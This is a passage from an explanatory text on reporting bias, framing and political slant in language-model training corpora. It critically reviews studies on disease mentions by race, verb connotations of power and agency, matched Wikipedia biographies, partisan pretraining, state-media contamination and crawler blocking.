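Labeling is one case of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed this gap using Google's counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time".

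For crashes, they could compare the text with official statistics. The mentions come from the whole web and many years, while the statistics cover crashes in the United States in 2006, so only the differences between the rows mean much.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

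A system that treated mentions as evidence of frequency would conclude that plane crashes are more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes.

Gordon and Van Durme attribute the gap to two habits. People leave out what their audience already knows, and they write about what interests others. They have reason to mention "a man with one leg" but not "a man with two legs". Similarly, they rarely say that a Canadian was born in Canada, but they might call someone "an Egyptian-born Canadian".

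Reporting bias weakens an association in text when the link is so familiar that writers don't state it. If most lawyers in a country are white and most readers assume so, few articles will contain the phrase "white lawyer", and the two words will be only weakly associated in the corpus.

Mentioning a group mainly in unusual or newsworthy cases creates or exaggerates an association between the group and those cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 suspects in a city's crime reports are immigrants and the rest were born locally. If reporters identify half of the immigrants as immigrants but only 2 percent of the locals as locals, the reports label 50 immigrants and 18 locals, so immigrants are about 74 percent of the labeled suspects. The corpus would associate immigrants with crime even if every report were accurate and polite.

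No simple correction can turn how often text mentions something into how common it is. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people also mention ordinary facts they care about, and leave out rare ones that seem trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. "Brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" in the phrase counts, at about 595,000 against 383,000, but red hair is far rarer in the population than those figures suggest. What people mention also varies by genre, so a corpus's associations depend partly on how its developers mix news, fiction and reference works.

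Some text reveals what writers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such constructions. The same idea applies to text about people, where "she was the only woman on the board" reveals more about boards than a count of "woman" near "board" does.

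### Diseases and race

Medicine is a good test case because many diseases have official statistics. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, for mentions of 18 diseases and checked for words about gender or race within a 100-word window. Gender words appeared near 43 percent of disease mentions, but race words appeared near only 8 percent. This fits the idea that writers can leave out race more easily than gender.

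When writers did mention race, they mentioned Black people most.

| Group | Share of race terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Hansen and colleagues suggest a white default may be part of the explanation, because writers who assume a patient is white have no reason to say so. By the share formula, if texts described Black and white patients in proportion to their populations, writers would have to state a Black patient's race nearly six times as often as a white patient's to produce these shares. But "black" can also refer to a color, and some of the 18 diseases, such as sarcoidosis, are more common among Black Americans. Disease rates can't fully explain these shares, since Black people's share of mentions exceeded their share of cases for every disease except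 hepatitis B.

A later count by an overlapping team seems to contradict this. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) searched The Pile for mentions of 89 diseases near words for demographic groups, and white people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of them. For the 15 diseases with official US rates that the team considered consistent enough to use, Indigenous people often had the highest rates but were near the bottom in mentions. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the text badly misrepresents reality.

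Their comparison doesn't account for the size of each group. If two groups have the same disease rate, the larger one has more patients and so would tend to be mentioned more often. Multiplying the rates by the population shares that Hansen and colleagues report gives a rough estimate of each group's share of cases. The table shows these estimates for diabetes in the five groups with both mentions and rates.

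| Group | Cases per 10,000 people | Estimated share of cases | Share of mentions in The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Black | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Asian | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

On this measure, The Pile mentions Indigenous people with diabetes more often than expected and white people about as often as expected. Hispanic people are the most clearly underrepresented group. By the same calculation, Black people make up a larger share of mentions than of cases for all 15 diseases, and Hispanic people a smaller share. White people make up a smaller share of mentions than of cases for 13 of the 15. The two studies' findings are therefore more consistent than their headline results suggest, and both fit a white default.

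These estimates are rough because the official rates are adjusted for age, The Pile includes text from outside the United States, and Chen and colleagues couldn't separate "white" as a race from "white blood cells". A proportional corpus may not be the right goal. Hansen and colleagues warn that matching population shares could nearly erase small groups such as Pacific Islanders. To learn that Indigenous people have an unusually high risk of diabetes, a model might need far more than 2 percent of its diabetes text to be about them.

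Chen and colleagues also tested whether models had learned the real pattern. They measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "diabetes patients are usually Hispanic in America", with different groups filled in, and ranked the groups by that probability. They compared these rankings with the official rates using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite orders. Across models of several sizes, with and without post-training, the median tau was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33.

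The scores are low partly because they compare the model's rankings with each group's disease rate. "Diabetes patients are usually white" is a claim about who makes up most of the patients, not about which group has the highest rate. By the estimates above, white people are the largest group of patients for all 15 diseases, so a model could correctly rank them first on that basis and still score badly.

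That can't account for every model's errors. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, ranked Asian people first for all 15 diseases, although they had the lowest rate of the five groups for 11 of the diseases and were not the largest group of patients for any. It also ranked Hispanic people last every time. The rankings hardly changed from one disease to the next, which suggests that the model was responding mostly to the words for the groups, not to anything it had learned about the diseases.

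Later studies have examined related questions but haven't repeated these counts. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) compared how often medical abbreviations appear in web corpora and in hospital notes, and found that the frequencies don't necessarily match. AVSS never appeared near its meaning in C4 or RedPajama, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the question about it. Doctors' shorthand is an example of reporting bias by genre, since people who use it at work have little reason to explain it on the web.

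*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) introduced a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and tested how models' tendency to prescribe opioids varied with the patient's demographic group. Models trained on the healthcare corpus overprescribed for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and for Middle Eastern or North African patients, and underprescribed for elderly patients. Models trained on general web text had different patterns, so replacing web pages with specialist medical text changed which groups the models treated differently but didn't eliminate the disparities.

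## How wording frames people without insulting them

Two doctors might record the same event as "the patient declined treatment" and "the patient refused treatment". Both sentences are accurate, and each adds one to a count of how often "patient" and "treatment" appear together. But they frame the patient differently, because "declined" suggests a considered choice and "refused" suggests stubbornness.

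Framing differs from sentiment, the overall positive or negative tone of a text. "She suffered years of neglect" has a negative tone, but "suffered" invites sympathy for her. Framing also differs from a stereotype, which is a belief about a whole group. "Refused" can make one patient look bad without mentioning any group. This word choice becomes a representational bias if doctors write "refused" more often about Black patients than about white patients who did the same thing.

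### Loaded words and doubtful claims

Wikipedia is a good place to look for framing because its editors try to remove it, often citing the site's neutral point of view policy when they correct a phrase. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky, in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), collected 16,819 such edits from 7,464 disputed articles and sorted a sample of 100 by type.

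Of these, 57 involved loaded words. One editor changed "McMansions" to "homes", and another changed "fantastic reproductions" of a painter's work to "accurate reproductions". Recasens and colleagues use the term "framing bias" only for this type.

The other 43 edits involved wording that subtly makes a claim seem more or less true, which Recasens and colleagues call epistemological bias. In one article, the writer Kuypers "claimed" that the American press favors liberal views. An editor changed the verb to "stated", because "claimed" casts doubt on what follows. "Pointed out" has the opposite effect, since people can only point out something that is true. One editor replaced it with "said" in an article about a conspiracy theory, while another added "points out" to a sentence about an author who called slavery horrible and cruel. According to Recasens and colleagues, a verb that implies a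 claim is true is unbiased if reliable sources agree on the claim, and biased if only one side accepts it. A list of suspicious verbs is therefore not enough to determine whether a sentence is biased.

This kind of wording can also disadvantage a group. If reporters wrote that women "claimed" and men "said" that a manager had harassed them, the women's accounts would seem less credible in the corpus.

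Words that frame people without insulting them are hard to find, even for readers who know that a sentence contains one. Recasens and colleagues took 230 sentences in which an editor had changed a single word and tested several ways of identifying that word.

| Method | Correct word found |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 2% |
| Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid | 10% |
| Classifier using lists of positive and negative words | 15% |
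| Classifier using 32 kinds of linguistic clue | 34% |
| Most common answer among crowd workers | 37% |

Current language models would probably do better than the 2013 classifiers. People may have scored low partly because some sentences had more than one questionable word, and only the editor's choice counted as correct. Still, the lists of positive and negative words found only about one biased word in seven, so measuring sentiment is a poor way to find this kind of bias.

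### What a verb implies

*Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) proposed a way to record what a verb implies about the people involved. When a writer says "x violated y", readers infer that the writer sides with y, that something bad happened to y, that y has value, and that y is probably unhappy. A connotation frame lists these implications for one verb. Crowd workers rated 1,000 verbs common in The New York Times. The frame for "suffer" records that the writer views the sufferer positively and the thing suffered negatively. The writer's view in a frame is close to regard, which is how positively a text portrays someone, as distinct from the text's overall tone.

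Sap and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, added two more properties, power and agency. Power is the authority a verb gives its subject over its object. A man who "implored" a tribunal to show mercy has less power than the tribunal, but one who "demanded" mercy has more. Agency is how decisive and able to drive their own story the subject seems, so a princess who "waited" for her prince has little agency.

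Suppose the roof of a building in Lagos leaks, the tenants write to the landlord for a month, and the landlord finally repairs it. Three newspapers could each describe this with a different verb. The illustrative scores below follow the definitions above, with +1 for high, 0 for neutral and −1 for low.

| Sentence | Tenants' power | Tenants' agency | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenants relied on the landlord for repairs. | −1 | −1 | The landlord decides and acts |
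| The tenants asked the landlord for repairs. | −1 | +1 | The tenants act, but the landlord decides |
| The tenants forced the landlord to make repairs. | +1 | +1 | The tenants act and get their way |

Researchers usually average such scores over every sentence that mentions a person or group. Across these three sentences, the tenants' power averages −0.33 and their agency 0.33. A sentiment classifier might well rate the third sentence most negative because of "forced", although it gives the tenants the most credit.

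These scores depend heavily on grammar. Crowd workers judged that about 73 percent of verbs give the subject more power than the object, and that about 78 percent give the subject high agency. A group can therefore score low because writers mostly describe what others do to it, which may be an accurate account of what happened. The ratings are also subjective. Workers gave the same power rating 56 percent of the time and the same agency rating 51 percent of the time, though they rarely chose opposite ratings. An average over thousands of verbs is more trustworthy than the score of any one sentence.

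Sap and colleagues tested the method on 772 film scripts. Women were under-represented, making up 34.6 percent of the characters. After adjusting for the amount of text about each character, they also found that men were more often the subjects of high-agency and high-power verbs.

### Why comparisons need matching

Groups can differ in average score because of what their members did rather than how writers describe them. Suppose biographies of generals average 0.8 for agency, because generals command and attack, and biographies of poets average 0.4. Suppose also that writers describe men and women in each occupation the same way. If everyone is a general or a poet, and three quarters of the men are generals and three quarters of the women are poets, the men average 0.7 and the women 0.5. The gap of 0.2 comes entirely from occupation.

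Era affects wording for a similar reason. A woman born in 1850 could not vote in most countries or hold most offices, so an accurate biography of her may use fewer high-agency verbs than one of a man born in 1950. Fame also affects wording, because famous people attract more editors, longer articles and more detailed accounts of their achievements.

Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, addressed this problem by pairing biographies. They collected 444,045 English Wikipedia articles about living people. For each article about a woman, for example, they looked for the article about a man with the most similar Wikipedia categories, such as "American short story writers". They gave rare categories more weight than common ones and discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

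Before matching, the words most typical of men's articles included "season", "League" and "club", because many of the men were athletes. After matching, words such as "himself" and "wife" replaced them.

Matching could even reverse a result. The table gives average article lengths in words for three groups of Americans.

| Group | Unmatched: group / others | Matched: group / others |
|---|---|---|
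| African American | 902 / 711 | 943 / 959 |
| Asian American | 738 / 711 | 792 / 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 / 711 | 1,017 / 1,027 |

Articles about Asian Americans were significantly shorter than articles about comparable people, while articles about the other two groups showed no significant difference. Without that matching, articles about all three groups were longer than average. Articles about women were also shorter than those about matched men, at 669 words against 792. They had fewer edits and existed in fewer languages, though the difference in edits may be partly because the women's articles were about 18 months newer.

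Field and colleagues measured section lengths, which show a kind of framing by emphasis. The "Personal Life" section took up 7.3 percent of the average article about a transgender woman, compared with 1.9 percent of the matched articles. These sections often focused on gender identity, which presents it as noteworthy only for transgender people.

The white default, in which race goes unmentioned when a person is white, complicated the racial comparison. Barack Obama's article was in the category "African American United States senators", while George W. Bush's was in "Governors of Texas", which doesn't mention race. Field and colleagues therefore had to compare each group with people whose categories didn't mention race, and they estimated that about 90 percent of those people were white.

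Differences that remain after matching can have several explanations. Editors may write differently about women, or the newspapers they rely on may do so. Two people in the same categories may also have had very different careers. Categories often include an occupation, but they don't measure fame, and researchers can't match on article length or number of languages when those are what they want to compare. If women need greater achievements to get an article, the women in each pair may be more accomplished than the men. Matching also leaves people out. Field and colleagues kept 64,828 of 108,915 women, and those they dropped may include many whose careers have few male counterparts.

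Matched results are the right evidence for whether writers treat similar people differently. But a language model trains on the unmatched text, where men and women differ in occupation. The raw difference therefore also matters for predicting what a model might learn, even when no writer is to blame for it.

### The same people in three languages

Comparing how different language editions of Wikipedia describe the same person is another way to control for the subject. After the mathematician Alan Turing was prosecuted in 1952 for being gay, he underwent hormone injections. In the English edition he "accepted" them, in the Spanish he "chose" them, and in the Russian he "preferred" them. Park, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia*, point out that "accepted" gives Turing little control, while the other two verbs make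 the injections look like his own decision. In this case the wording that gives him more agency is arguably more misleading, because it hides the coercion.

Park and colleagues compared 1,340 biographies of LGBT people in these three languages with biographies of people in similar Wikipedia categories. They needed the comparison group because one language's verbs might be more forceful in general. They scored power, agency and sentiment with a classifier trained on verbs that speakers of each language had rated in context.

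LGBT people scored significantly higher than the comparison group on all three measures in English, and significantly lower on all three in Russian. In Spanish, they scored lower on all three, but only the difference in agency was significant. The LGBT people were the same in every language, so differences between their lives can't explain the different results.

The classifier was far from accurate, however, and Park and colleagues recommend using it to find articles worth reading rather than treating its results as final. When they read the articles about the activist Cleve Jones, they found that the Russian one described threats and a violent attack after he announced that he had HIV, while the English one left these out and concentrated on his projects. The Russian passage gave Jones low power and agency, but an editor who deleted it to raise his score would also delete a fact about how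 people treated him.

### How Wikipedias describe their own wars

In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) applied verb scores to 16,058 articles in 20 language editions, covering 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. Within each article, they compared the side that speaks the edition's language with its enemy, so the battle and the editors were the same for both sides.

Seven editions showed a significant difference in power or agency. Hebrew, Japanese and Russian articles gave their own side more power and agency, and English articles gave theirs more agency. Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles gave their own side less of both. The other 13 editions showed no significant difference, so editors don't uniformly favor their own side.

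Much of the pattern reflects which side won. Across the 20 editions, the share of battles won correlated at 0.95 with the gap in power between the speakers' own side and the enemy. Japanese speakers' side won 61 percent of its battles, and Arabic speakers' side won 31 percent. An accurate account of a victory will usually use verbs such as "captured" more often for the winner.

The gap in power still differed between languages after Xia and Gomez-Zara adjusted for the result of each battle and for editing patterns, such as how much a few editors dominated an article. On a scale where each side's score runs from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.34 higher in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.40 lower in Vietnamese ones. The estimated difference between winning and losing a battle was 0.28. The adjustment is coarse, because it treats a quick win the same as a win after a long siege. All the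 factors together explained only about 16 percent of the variation.

Framing can arise from the habits of a genre. Russian battle articles often record medals for bravery, including posthumous ones, and "award" made up 3 percent of the verbs in favorable descriptions of the Russian side, compared with 0.02 percent in the Japanese equivalent. Each sentence about a medal may be true, but readers see more decorated soldiers on one side.

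The biggest doubt is about translation. Xia and Gomez-Zara translated all the articles into English before scoring them, and sent the English ones through Spanish and back. Park and colleagues had found that a classifier run on machine-translated text did worse than one trained in the original language. For agency in Russian, a standard accuracy score fell from 49.9 to 24.2 out of 100. Xia and Gomez-Zara asked native speakers of four languages to check 50 examples each, though, and agreement on power and agency didn't differ significantly between languages. Agreement on sentiment was lower, so their sentiment results are less reliable.

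They also report that editions describe wars similarly when neither language community took part, with similarity scores between 0.7 and 0.9. These scores cover only uninvolved editions, so by themselves they can't show how much involvement changes an account. If the conclusion is right, it matters for English-only corpora, which contain only the English edition's account of wars that English-speaking countries fought.

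### Agency in text written by models

Language models can produce similar differences. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) used 5,400 prompts to have three now-old models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) write biographies, professor reviews and reference letters about people of different genders and races. A classifier labeled each sentence as agentic if it showed someone leading or taking initiative, or communal if it showed someone helping or caring for others. They then subtracted the communal share from the agentic share. If 70 percent of the sentences about a man are agentic and 30 percent are communal, his score is 40 points.

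GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 wrote the least agentic reviews for Black professors, particularly Black women. The classifier used to identify agentic language was right about 92 percent of the time in tests, compared with 47 percent for matching words against a list and 52 percent for a sentiment-based method. Sentiment barely separates agentic praise such as "bold and decisive" from praise such as "warm and supportive," because both are compliments.

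Wan and Chang also conclude that the models' text had larger gender differences than human writing, but the evidence for this is weaker. They had human-written biographies and professor reviews for comparison but no human-written reference letters, so they used letters that a language model had written from detailed biographical information. They also built the classifier's training data by having GPT-3.5 rephrase sentences, so the classifier may recognize agency more easily in a model's prose than in a student's review.

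Newer results suggest that the difference persists in some settings. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 62,873 bedtime stories that 16 models were prompted to write for either a son or a daughter. Stories for sons had more agency and less communion, meaning warmth and connection with others, than stories for daughters. Age may have a similar effect. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) examines who solves the problem and who needs help in generated stories. The sentence in its title praises Margaret, but "despite" implies that older women are seldom eager for change.

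In other settings the gap nearly disappears. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a language model used biographies to write 400 essays about men and 400 about women. With a neutral prompt, 61.0 percent of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 59.1 percent of those about women, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A gender-biased prompt left agency almost unchanged in the essays about men but lowered it by about 1.7 standard deviations in the essays about women.

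Models' wording resembles that of Wikipedia and the rest of the web, but this doesn't establish that the training text caused it. Wan and Chang, like Muthukumarana and colleagues, compared outputs from existing models under different prompts, so neither study isolates the effect of the training text. Post-training could also produce the difference, for example if human reviewers prefer warmer letters about women. The student essays show that the prompt has a large effect too. In Wan and Chang's tests, adding an instruction to avoid bias reduced Llama 3's overall bias score from 56.8 to 34.0 but raised Mistral's from 45.8 to 57.1, although neither model's training text had changed.

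Researchers could test the effect of wording directly by training two models on copies of the same corpus, one of which replaces low-agency verbs about women with high-agency ones wherever the facts allow. If the models then wrote about women differently given the same prompts, the corpus's wording would be the cause. Testing both models again after identical post-training would show how much of that difference reaches an assistant's users.

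## Political slant in training text

In US law, the tax on large inheritances is called the "estate tax", but many of its opponents call it the "death tax". A writer's choice of name can signal a political position.

A document's political leaning is its overall position, which may be left, right or neither. A stance is its position on a single policy. A web page on which a trade union demands higher pensions and tighter limits on immigration has a clear stance on both policies but no clear leaning, because people usually consider higher pensions left-wing and tighter immigration limits right-wing. The slant of a corpus is the imbalance across all its documents. A corpus can be slanted even if most of its documents have nothing to do with politics.

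### How much text leans left or right

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured political slant in the training data of three open models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026). They took random samples of 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 from most of the other collections, excluding code and mathematics. Removing non-English text left 473,837 documents from Dolma 3.

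Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B, then labeled each document left, right or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document kept the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, it kept Gemma's label.

| Collection | Use | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training, Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
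| Dolmino 3 | Late pre-training, Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training, Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Post-training, Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

About 94 percent of the Dolma 3 documents were neutral. Neutral text across the six collections was mostly material such as casual conversation, programming help and cancer research. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection. The post-training data contained less political text but had a higher ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents, at 6.28, although that figure is based on only 523 right-leaning documents.

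Left-leaning and right-leaning documents both discussed the federal government, climate and China. Left-leaning documents also tended to cover the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, affordable housing and gender equality. Right-leaning documents had more discussion of taxes, Christianity, gun laws and policing.

The classifiers may understate the leftward skew. On 2,923 hand-labeled American news articles, the classifiers found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. If they missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77. On 145 documents from the training data itself, they found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones, which would imply a ratio of about 1.9.

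False alarms could instead make the measured ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents too high, because neutral documents are so common. If the classifiers wrongly marked one neutral document in a hundred as left-leaning and none as right-leaning, the true ratio in Dolma 3 would be only about 1.3. The classifiers' instructions make some such errors likely. They list "estate tax" as a left-leaning term and "death tax" as a right-leaning one, so a lawyer's plain explanation of the estate tax might count as evidence of a left-wing view.

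As a second check, Ceron and colleagues matched documents to news outlets and found that 85.9 percent of the matched documents in RefinedWeb and 84.6 percent in Dolma 3 came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, so even a corpus with the same number of documents from each outlet would be 79 percent left-leaning by this measure. They also describe the check as independent of the classifiers, but it includes only documents that the classifiers had marked as left or right. The check supports the direction of the skew but gives little evidence of its size.

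### Do models share their corpora's positions?

To compare corpora with models, Ceron and colleagues measured stances on eight policies. GPT-5.4 mini decided whether each political document supported or opposed each policy, and they computed

$$S = \frac{F - A}{F + A}$$

where $F$ is the number of documents in favor and $A$ the number against. The score runs from −1 to 1. These are the counts for RefinedWeb.

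| Policy | In favor | Against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| More social welfare | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Budget restraint | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
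| Free-market economic policy | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The slant varies a lot by issue. Documents favoring environmental protection outnumber those against it by almost four to one, but RefinedWeb is nearly evenly divided on migration.

Researchers tested the models on 239 statements, such as a proposal for free childcare, from websites that help European voters choose a party. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, with different wordings and instructions, and the researchers used its answers to score it on each policy. The correlation between the models' scores and those of their training data averaged 0.88 across seven pairings.

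That number is less informative than it looks because five of the seven pairings involve versions of Olmo 3, and each correlation is based on eight points. The correlation for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia and The Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not significant, partly because Pythia gave so many unusable answers.

A model's scores can also correlate highly with its corpus's without the model having learned the corpus's position on each issue. Suppose a model scored 0.5 on the first four policies in the table, which Ceron and colleagues code as left-wing, and −0.5 on the other four. Its scores would correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly more than Falcon 2's do, even though it would give migration and free markets the same score. Most of the correlation could therefore come from a general political lean that the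 model and corpus share.

The correlations also can't show that a model got its political slant from its own corpus. The four pre-training corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2 would probably match Dolma 3 about as well as it matches its own corpus, RefinedWeb. Ceron and colleagues note that their results are associations and don't establish that changing the data would change the model.

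Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more questions and added a comparison with the public. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. At least 1,500 Americans had said whether they agreed with the court on each case. In a case about religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, 77.4 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the court.

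Researchers asked eight models the same questions, 30 times each. To estimate a corpus's position, they searched it for keywords from each court case, such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document they found supported the ruling.

Xu and colleagues could examine the exact pre-training corpus of only two models, both versions of OLMo. These models correlated with that corpus, Dolma, at 0.63 and 0.57. Most models showed no significant correlation with the public, Democrats or Republicans. Xu and colleagues also tested whether the differences between correlations could be due to chance, and found that both OLMo models and GPT-4o matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the human groups.

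Two models were exceptions. Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed training data, was 0.53, not significantly higher than its 0.48 correlation with Democrats. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the English corpora tested, perhaps because it had learned from text in other languages.

A correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60 percent of the variation between cases unexplained. Llama's ratings correlated at only 0.68 with human ratings on 80 documents, and any political lean in Llama could make the corpora's slant look closer to that of language models than it is. Still, the results suggest that a model's answers are a poor substitute for an opinion poll.

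Other evidence suggests that post-training contributes to models' political slant. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared models on four measures, including their policy recommendations and how favorably they wrote about politicians. Every chatbot leaned left overall. Base models also leaned left, but much less. Their answers were often incoherent, which may have hidden some of the lean.

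In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven base models and the chat models built from them. They described invented conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no significant preference about China before post-training, but afterwards it favored China at odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings that these questions don't reveal.

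These findings conflict less than they seem to because they cover different subjects. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as its later versions on domestic policy, while Bladon and Bent asked about rivalries between countries. A training corpus may well determine which way a model leans on some subjects and have little effect on others.

### Training on partisan text

Experiments can test cause and effect by changing the training text. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pre-training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful, so any effect would come mostly from text that a toxicity filter would keep.

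"From Pretraining Data to Political Biases" (Feng et al., 2023) measured how training on partisan text changed language models' political leanings. It used the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score from −10 to 10. Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text to the right. The largest shift highlighted in the paper was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal) after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

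Most shifts were much smaller. Training on Reddit changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and training on news changed it by 0.64. Shifts in opposite directions probably cancel in these averages, because a six-point shift from one of the three Reddit corpora would otherwise make the Reddit average at least two. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, didn't push the model to the extremes.

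The shifts also affected practical tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 on hate speech against Black people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored slightly higher, at 86.9 against 86.2. For misinformation, models tended to be stricter with outlets with the opposite political leaning. These gaps are small, but they would affect many decisions in a moderation system that handles millions of posts.

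The test is a weak measure. Critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and it focuses on Western disputes. The experiment shows that non-toxic partisan text can shift a small model's political slant, but extra training on concentrated partisan text differs from training on trillions of tokens with a mild slant.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would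 miss most of the copies.

Researchers gave Llama 2 13B extra pre-training on different kinds of Chinese text, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles from state-controlled news, the model answered questions in Chinese more favorably to China's government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on similar events had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages, so neither the language nor the subject fully explains the result. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, which probably made it easier to influence than a model trained on a lot of Chinese text.

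Commercial models have probably learned from state media text too. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from that text, several models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases. Messing, a co-author of the study, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

### Publishers that block crawlers

Publishers also influence the political mix of training text by deciding which crawlers to admit. A site can use its robots.txt file to list the crawlers it wants to keep out, and OpenAI and Common Crawl both respect these lists. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* examined these files for 3,668 news outlets in 2025. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. Outlets with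 a good record for accuracy also blocked it more often than those with a poor one (55.4 percent compared with 3.7 percent).

The study also sorted about 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared their links on Twitter. Among sites with a mixed audience, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of sites that one party's voters shared far more than the other's. The pattern was similar for Common Crawl's crawler. In September 2022, before the main wave of blocking, the two groups' blocking rates barely differed.

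Over the same period, the share of FineWeb's tokens from these one-sided sites rose from 27.7 percent in 2020 to 31.0 percent in 2025. If blocking removed 18.5 percent of the text from mixed-audience sites and 7 percent of the text from one-sided sites, the share formula for filters would put the one-sided share at about 30.4 percent. Blocking could therefore account for most of the increase, but this rough estimate assumes that sites that block are about as large as those that don't. The study includes no claim that blocking caused the change, and the growth figures in its discussion section are much larger than those in its results.

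Blocking mainly removes centrist text, so it can make a corpus more polarized without making it more left-wing. It might even reduce the left's lead among news outlets. If left-leaning outlets supplied twice as much text as right-leaning ones, losing 19.6 percent of the left-leaning text and 4.1 percent of the right-leaning text would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.7.

The effect also differs between AI companies. Publishers including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde blocked other AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's under licensing agreements.

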